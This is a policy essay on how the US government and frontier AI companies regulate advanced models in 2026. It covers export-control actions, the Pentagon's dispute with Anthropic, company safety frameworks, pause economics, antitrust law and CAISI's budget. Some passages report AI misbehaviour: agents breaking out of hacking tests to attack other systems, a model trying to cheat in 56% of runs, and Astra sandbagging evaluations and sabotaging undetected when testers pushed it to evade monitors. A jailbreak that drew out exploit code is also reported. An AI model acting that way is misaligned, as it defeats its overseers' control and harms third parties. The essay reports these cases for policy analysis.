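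Anthropic's technical defense is easier to assess. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but officials don't seem to have published any technical evidence against it.

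On June 18, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, was one of the signers. The signers asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the public-notice process that the statute requires for the emerging-technology power. Kessler's later point about interagency review doesn't obviously answer that last question, since he was talking about is-informed letters in general.

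On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organizations and to its foreign staff, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

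Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The letter therefore led to a tighter safeguard in eighteen days. Whether that safeguard was worth taking a product away from its users depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the public has seen tests from only one side.

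### The request to delay GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

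The government doesn't appear to have issued a legal order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. Lutnick warned him not to release it without approval, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick had just shut down a competitor's models with a letter, so his warning was presumably hard to ignore.

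OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also says that the model did not reach the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, and that it was cooperating because this was the quickest way to a broad release.

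CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

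This was probably correct as a statement of law, but it did not accurately describe what had happened to Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Kessler was more candid when Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. The review is legally voluntary, but a company that skips it has reason to expect the bureau to use those tools.

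### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also set terms for AI companies as a very large customer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the later court opinion.

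The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. If Hegseth had only stopped buying Claude, there would have been little to argue about.

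Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an agency head can exclude a supplier and also stop contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The agency head must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An excluded developer can still sell to the public, but it may lose private customers too, because a large company that does some defense work may find it simpler to drop the developer than to keep two sets of tools.

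Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on March 26 while the case went on, and the government appealed, according to a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the other case. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against a critic and called the government's evidence "slim". She also found it hard to believe that officials saw the company as a saboteur, because the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

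The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reports that the court refused in April to pause the designation. On September 25, it ruled two to one for the department.

The judges disagreed mainly about what counts as a "supply chain risk". The act defines it as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this describes foreign spies and other bad actors, not an American company enforcing an openly stated contract term. The majority held that motive didn't matter. It looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to the comparison of the two rulings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that dislikes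 the result. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson concluded that Congress had meant the act for "nefarious actors" who work by deception.

The department's practical case is stronger than the label suggests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. An officer can't rely on software that may refuse an order in the middle of a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument on behalf of a think tank that backs the department. Thayer accepts that a company is free to decline military business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created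 when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one to bar contractors from using Claude, especially for work in which the two prohibitions would never come up. On the majority's reading, many sellers of ordinary software could count as supply-chain risks, because most licenses restrict what the buyer may do and some sellers can enforce those restrictions remotely.

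On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won under one statute, but its loss under the other is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

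Officials acted against Anthropic in March for placing too many limits on its model, and in June for placing too few. The two decisions concerned different limits, and a government could reasonably want a model that follows soldiers' instructions and refuses hackers' requests. But a developer would have had trouble predicting either decision from what the government had published.

### The Defense Production Act

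The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders that are necessary for national defense and to fill them before anyone else's. Officials could use it to get computing power or access to a model from an unwilling developer. It is doubtful that they could demand a version without the developer's usual restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The act also lets the government collect information from industry, which was the legal basis for Biden's reporting requirement. The act would be poorly suited to stopping a model's release, because its main powers are for getting things made and delivered.

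### Speed and secrecy against predictability

The best argument for leaving all this to officials' discretion is speed. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release. Congress has been debating frontier AI for more than two years, and even the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first requirements. If the jailbreak had really given Mythos's abilities to anyone with an account, 180 days would have been far too long. Discretion also lets officials reverse an action that turns out to be too broad, as Lutnick did within three weeks. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

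Some secrecy is also justified. Publishing a hacking test would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Officials who learn of a jailbreak shouldn't describe it in a public notice before the company has fixed it.

But while this justifies keeping the test secret, it does little to justify secrecy about the rest of the framework. The government could publish who decides, how long they have to decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees, without helping hackers. Mayer Brown suggests a way to publish more. Once officials know which technical features concern them, they could list those features in a temporary category that the export regulations already contain for newly sensitive items. Every developer would then know roughly where the line was.

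Without a published standard, it is also impossible to tell whether officials are treating companies equally. Anthropic got a legal order and a threat of prosecution, while OpenAI got a request and a two-week delay. The difference could be innocent, since Fable was already on the market and GPT-5.6 wasn't, and OpenAI had been discussing its model with the administration since before the Fable shutdown. But Anthropic was also suing the government, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling it out. If the criteria had been published, Lutnick could have refuted this by pointing to the one that Fable had failed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

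Courts are a limited check on these powers. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued over the June letter, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers. But a case about an order that lasted eighteen days can easily become moot before a judge decides it. Procurement cases are also slow. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude from its systems passed in early September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The majority in that case wrote that national-security judgments call for "more deference" from judges.

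Developers also have reasons not to sue. A company that expects to release a new model every few months needs the goodwill of the people who will review it. Anthropic complied with the June letter and negotiated. It objected more to the process than to the government having the power to block deployments. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written on the day of the shutdown, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

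The next administration will inherit the discretion this one has used. Biden's administration issued an export rule in January 2025 that covered model weights, and Trump's announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. A president who takes office in January 2029 could drop the voluntary review just as quickly. They could also keep Lutnick's theory that access to a model is an export, and send the next letter to a different company.

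## Can AI companies regulate themselves?

Employees of the company that built a frontier model nearly always decide whether it is safe enough to release. State laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies choose its contents, and the federal review depends on their consent. Companies therefore use these frameworks to set many of the rules that a regulator would set in another industry.

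### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. Each company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for how much a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available to them in 2021. OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, asking it about each stage from the first idea to the release of the weapon. A worrying score can lead to closer study, sometimes with outside experts or laboratory work.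 A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its users or restricting who gets access. If a model reaches "Critical", for example because it could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

Test scores often don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are released before such studies end. In all three frameworks, someone at the company has to make the judgment.

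The companies also set different thresholds. All three have one for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI-accelerated research | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation | Models improve five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | Progress accelerates "substantially" from historical rates |
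| Planned response | More security, monitoring and reporting | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | More security, and a written safety case before release or risky internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk from others, but then its board and a separate trust must approve | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | For misuse, Google may count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk |

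All three companies' second test is, in effect, whether AI can do their researchers' jobs. Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined gain would rise from ninefold to 81-fold.

OpenAI has a board committee that oversees its leaders' decisions. The company can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google doesn't name the people who accept the risk that remains after safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

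### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that acts on its own with software tools.

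On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company's Astra model was Critical. During one test, the model had found and used two software flaws that nobody knew about. In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

This case reflects fairly well on the framework. OpenAI found a dangerous capability, slowed down, added protections and told the public. It also published some unflattering results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected.

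But OpenAI also set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were enough. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still saying that it would update the framework. A government agency might have made the same decision about Astra, but it would probably have had to write down the standard first.

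### The case for leaving it to the companies

A developer's staff can see a model during training and stop a run the same day. No outsider can judge as well which of hundreds of experiments is dangerous. Developers can also change their own rules quickly. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in 2026 alone, while the state laws still use a computation threshold from 2023.

Companies have spent substantial amounts of money on precautions that no American law specifically required. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic developed classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons because its own policy required them before release.

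Good practices also spread between companies without government involvement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight of which had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also volunteered for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. States have also copied the companies' idea of a framework into law.

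Customers are another reason for AI companies to make their models safe. A business that lets an AI agent into its systems doesn't want the agent to delete files or make unauthorized payments, and it can switch to a competitor. A scandal also makes it harder for a company to hire researchers and easier for legislators to pass a strict law. On this view, companies will compete to build safer models because safer models are better products.

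That argument is convincing for harms that customers can see and suffer themselves, but much less so for catastrophic risk, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers and the company might never get a second chance. Customers also dislike some safeguards. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow down or block some legitimate work, which gives customers a reason to prefer a less careful competitor.

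### The record since 2023

The first big test of self-regulation was a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, including commitments to test models, protect their weights and share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric based on the commitments to score what companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

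A low score could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had acted without disclosing it. The study's scores don't always show which, because the commitments were often vaguely worded and the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what many of them had done. The frontier developers did respond to the commitments, or were already doing much of what they had promised, but it would be generous to call a score of 60% a success when they had agreed to the commitments themselves.

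Companies can also change their own promises. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Its 2025 framework replaced this limit with a standard based on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic made a smaller change. In 2024, it admitted in its log of policy changes that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic had a sensible reason, since rushing makes tests worse, but companies usually can't extend a regulator's deadline themselves.

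#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained the strongest promise in the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026.

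Anthropic gave several reasons for not keeping its promise. Its ambiguous test results gave it only a weak case for asking others to act, and the federal government had shown little interest in safety. Some of the protections required at the policy's higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would violate the policy's spirit.

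Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it already had that freedom before it had a policy.

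In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the organizers cited the February decision, among other things. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with making substantial sacrifices to take bold stands, but argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

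Anthropic's reasoning about what a single company can achieve is hard to fault, but it is close to an admission that self-regulation fails at the highest levels of risk. Anthropic concludes in the policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

#### What METR found

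The rewritten policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has let METR review parts of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that differ from those their developers intended.

METR gave its verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. To its credit, Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact the review.

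The reviews of November 5 went further but exposed a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the best evidence for them.

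METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold on July 8, so that AI that makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be does not cross it if the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process and has struggled to define one.

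On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Under its policy, Anthropic must now get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report, and its two remaining promises to delay can now apply. It doesn't otherwise have to stop or slow down.

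Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, Gyges argues, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. The reviews show that METR is willing to criticize Anthropic in public. They don't show that it could stop the company from doing anything, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. (Whether private auditors could have real power is a separate question.)

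#### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI has since tested how readily its models do this by giving them the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

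OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The company had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests with tools on its more capable models, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

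Anthropic has disclosed that its agents also escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 2026. OpenAI responded faster than any agency would have and spent more than a cynic might expect, but it acted after agents had attacked another company, and outsiders had no way to require the monitoring beforehand. Published promises are also hard to enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their main policy separate from the document they publish to comply with state law, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it released its own. A state attorney general may therefore have trouble suing over a promise that appears only in the main policy.

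### A pause that both companies want and neither makes

A numerical example makes Anthropic's argument about competitors easier to assess. Suppose two equal companies are each deciding whether to pause development for six months. If both continue, each earns $50 billion. If both pause, each earns $40 billion. If only one pauses, it loses customers to the other and earns $10 billion, while the other earns $70 billion.

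Continuing is also dangerous. Each company that continues adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both companies $150 billion each. That is an expected loss of $15 billion to each company if one continues and $30 billion if both do. After subtracting these losses, the results in billions of dollars are:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −5, B gets 55 |
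| **A continues** | A gets 55, B gets −5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (55 instead of 40) or continues (20 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 20 each, although both would prefer a joint pause, which would give them 40 each. This can happen even if neither is greedy or careless about safety. An executive who publicly says that the industry should slow down and then releases the next model on schedule may sincerely want a slowdown the whole time.

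A government can change the result by fining any company that continues. With a fine above $25 billion, each company would pause regardless of what it expected the other to do. A fine of $20 billion would work only if each company trusted the other to pause. If A expected B to continue, A would lose $5 billion by pausing but break even after the fine by continuing, so it would continue. If officials caught only half the violators, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion. The three state frontier laws allow at most $1 million for a first violation. An order to stop, backed by criminal penalties, would be more realistic.

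The example assumes that the companies bear enough of the damage to want a pause. If the accident cost each company $40 billion instead of $150 billion, both would get 42 by continuing and would prefer that to a joint pause, even if the public lost trillions. Even perfect coordination between the companies could then lead to a decision that is wrong for everyone else.

A US law can't directly stop a Chinese developer, which would keep adding to the risk while American companies paused. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the American companies are. With a one-year lead, they could pause for six months and stay ahead, but with a three-month lead they would fall behind.

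Real companies also differ in how advanced they are. A developer that is far ahead can pause without losing much, which is why Anthropic still promises to delay in that position. One that is behind would welcome a pause that applied only to the leader, and might support a capability threshold for that reason.

Cooperation is easier when companies face a similar choice repeatedly, as AI companies do every few months. Each could agree to pause for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains $15 billion once and then loses $20 billion in every later round. Cheating is unprofitable if each round has at least a 43% chance of being followed by another. But a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead doesn't need to worry about later rounds.

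Self-regulation also requires a way to detect cheating, and companies train their models in private. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted by Gyges.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

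Antitrust law allows a company to pause alone, as OpenAI did in August, but competitors who agree to pause together risk violating it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to sell less is a textbook violation, and a joint delay of new models looks a lot like such an agreement.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that this was a question for Congress. AI companies could argue that their agreement covers research methods and safety standards more than sales, and a judge might then weigh its benefits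 to competition against its harms. The risk would still be considerable, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers' case looks difficult, because executives can say similar things without agreeing on anything. But public statements were enough to draw a lawsuit, and a signed agreement to pause would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

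Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of this work, since companies can share research or warn one another about jailbreaks at fairly low legal risk. But a joint pause probably does need government permission.

When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put a question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because an exemption for safety talks could also give four or five dominant companies a chance to discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. But guidance wouldn't solve the problem, because customers can still sue over a plan after the Justice Department tells the companies that it doesn't intend to.

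Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that covers private suits, or order the pause itself, which would make an agreement among the companies unnecessary. The president's one route without a new statute is the Defense Production Act, which provides an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that companies make under government supervision for national defense. To use it here, officials would have to argue that slower AI development makes the country safer, and the Trump administration has mostly argued the opposite.

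## Does the government know enough to regulate?

Officials need to be able to tell when a model is dangerous before they can sensibly order a pause or decide that none is needed. In the federal government, that job falls mainly to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus toward national security. By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its job is much the same.

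The comparison between Washington and the companies is less lopsided than CAISI's size suggests, because each side has things the other can't easily get.

| | Frontier developers | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See their own models throughout training, but not their rivals' | Has classified intelligence, but sees mainly what developers choose to show it |
| Expertise | Employ most of the people who have built frontier models | Has a small expert team at CAISI, plus weapons scientists and intelligence staff elsewhere |
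| Money | Billions of dollars a year each | About $15 million for CAISI in 2026 |
| Speed | Can stop a training run the same day | Can issue an order in days, but takes months to hire people or write rules |
| Power to compel | Only over their own staff and customers | Can have subpoenas, inspections and penalties if Congress provides them; CAISI has none |
| Public legitimacy | Answer to their owners | Answers to voters and courts |

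### Seventeen tasks on $15 million

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025. CAISI's staff test models for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, compare American models with foreign ones, write voluntary standards and coordinate with other agencies. They are also the industry's main government contact for testing.

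Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about those three agreements without saying why, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Leading companies still take part, according to CAISI's website, but no law requires them to submit a model or act on the testers' findings.

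CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, the money from Congress is "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for AI research at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

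For comparison, the top tier of the FRONTIER Act is for developers that spend $10 billion over three years, an average of $3.33 billion a year. A company that only just reached that tier would spend $222 for every dollar in CAISI's budget, and several companies might be in it. The ratio doesn't prove that CAISI is too small, because testing a model costs far less than building one. It would be better to compare CAISI's budget with what its tasks would cost.

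IFP sorted the tasks into four kinds of work and estimated the staff each would need. It talked to people at leading AI evaluation organizations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar institutions, including Britain's AI Security Institute. It budgeted about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, which is the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington ($195,200) multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. The four kinds of work come to $52 million, nearly half of it for developing tests and standards. Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing bring the total for an "equipped" center to $84 million a year. A "limited" center, which could do little beyond basic tests of new American and foreign models, would need $26 million.

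At IFP's rate, CAISI's actual budget would pay for about 43 technical employees if it spent nothing on computing, managers or travel.

The $84 million estimate is more likely too low than too high. IFP expects most tests to last many years before they need major updates, but Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests. The estimate also allows less than $6 million a year for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year for a larger center with 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, partly for a computing facility secure enough to hold model weights that foreign governments would want to steal.

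Trump's budget request for 2027 included $27 million for CAISI, close to the cost of IFP's limited center. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington in the spring. Congress doesn't seem to have provided the money yet. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would cut NIST as a whole by 29.6%, to $1.3 billion, and the summary in the committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* has no separate figure for CAISI. The Senate's version was still a committee draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

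The same House bill would greatly expand the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which can take a model offline, while cutting funding for the parent agency of CAISI, which can test models. The bureau would get an extra $215 million, about fourteen times CAISI's entire budget, though most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with frontier models.

A separate bill by Obernolte would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million for it, which Congress would still have to appropriate. A House rule stopped members from proposing more. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million. The House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

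### Pay, hiring and the people who know

Ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could raise total pay to at most $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The brief also cites a report that Meta has offered pay packages of up to $1.5 billion, enough to fund CAISI for a century.

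Besides taking a pay cut, someone who leaves an AI company for the government usually has to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which may be worth much more than the salary they give up. Until 2028, agencies can skip some of the slow federal hiring process for AI jobs, and they can get permission to pay above the usual limit for critical positions. But these exceptions mostly help agencies hire people who already want the job.

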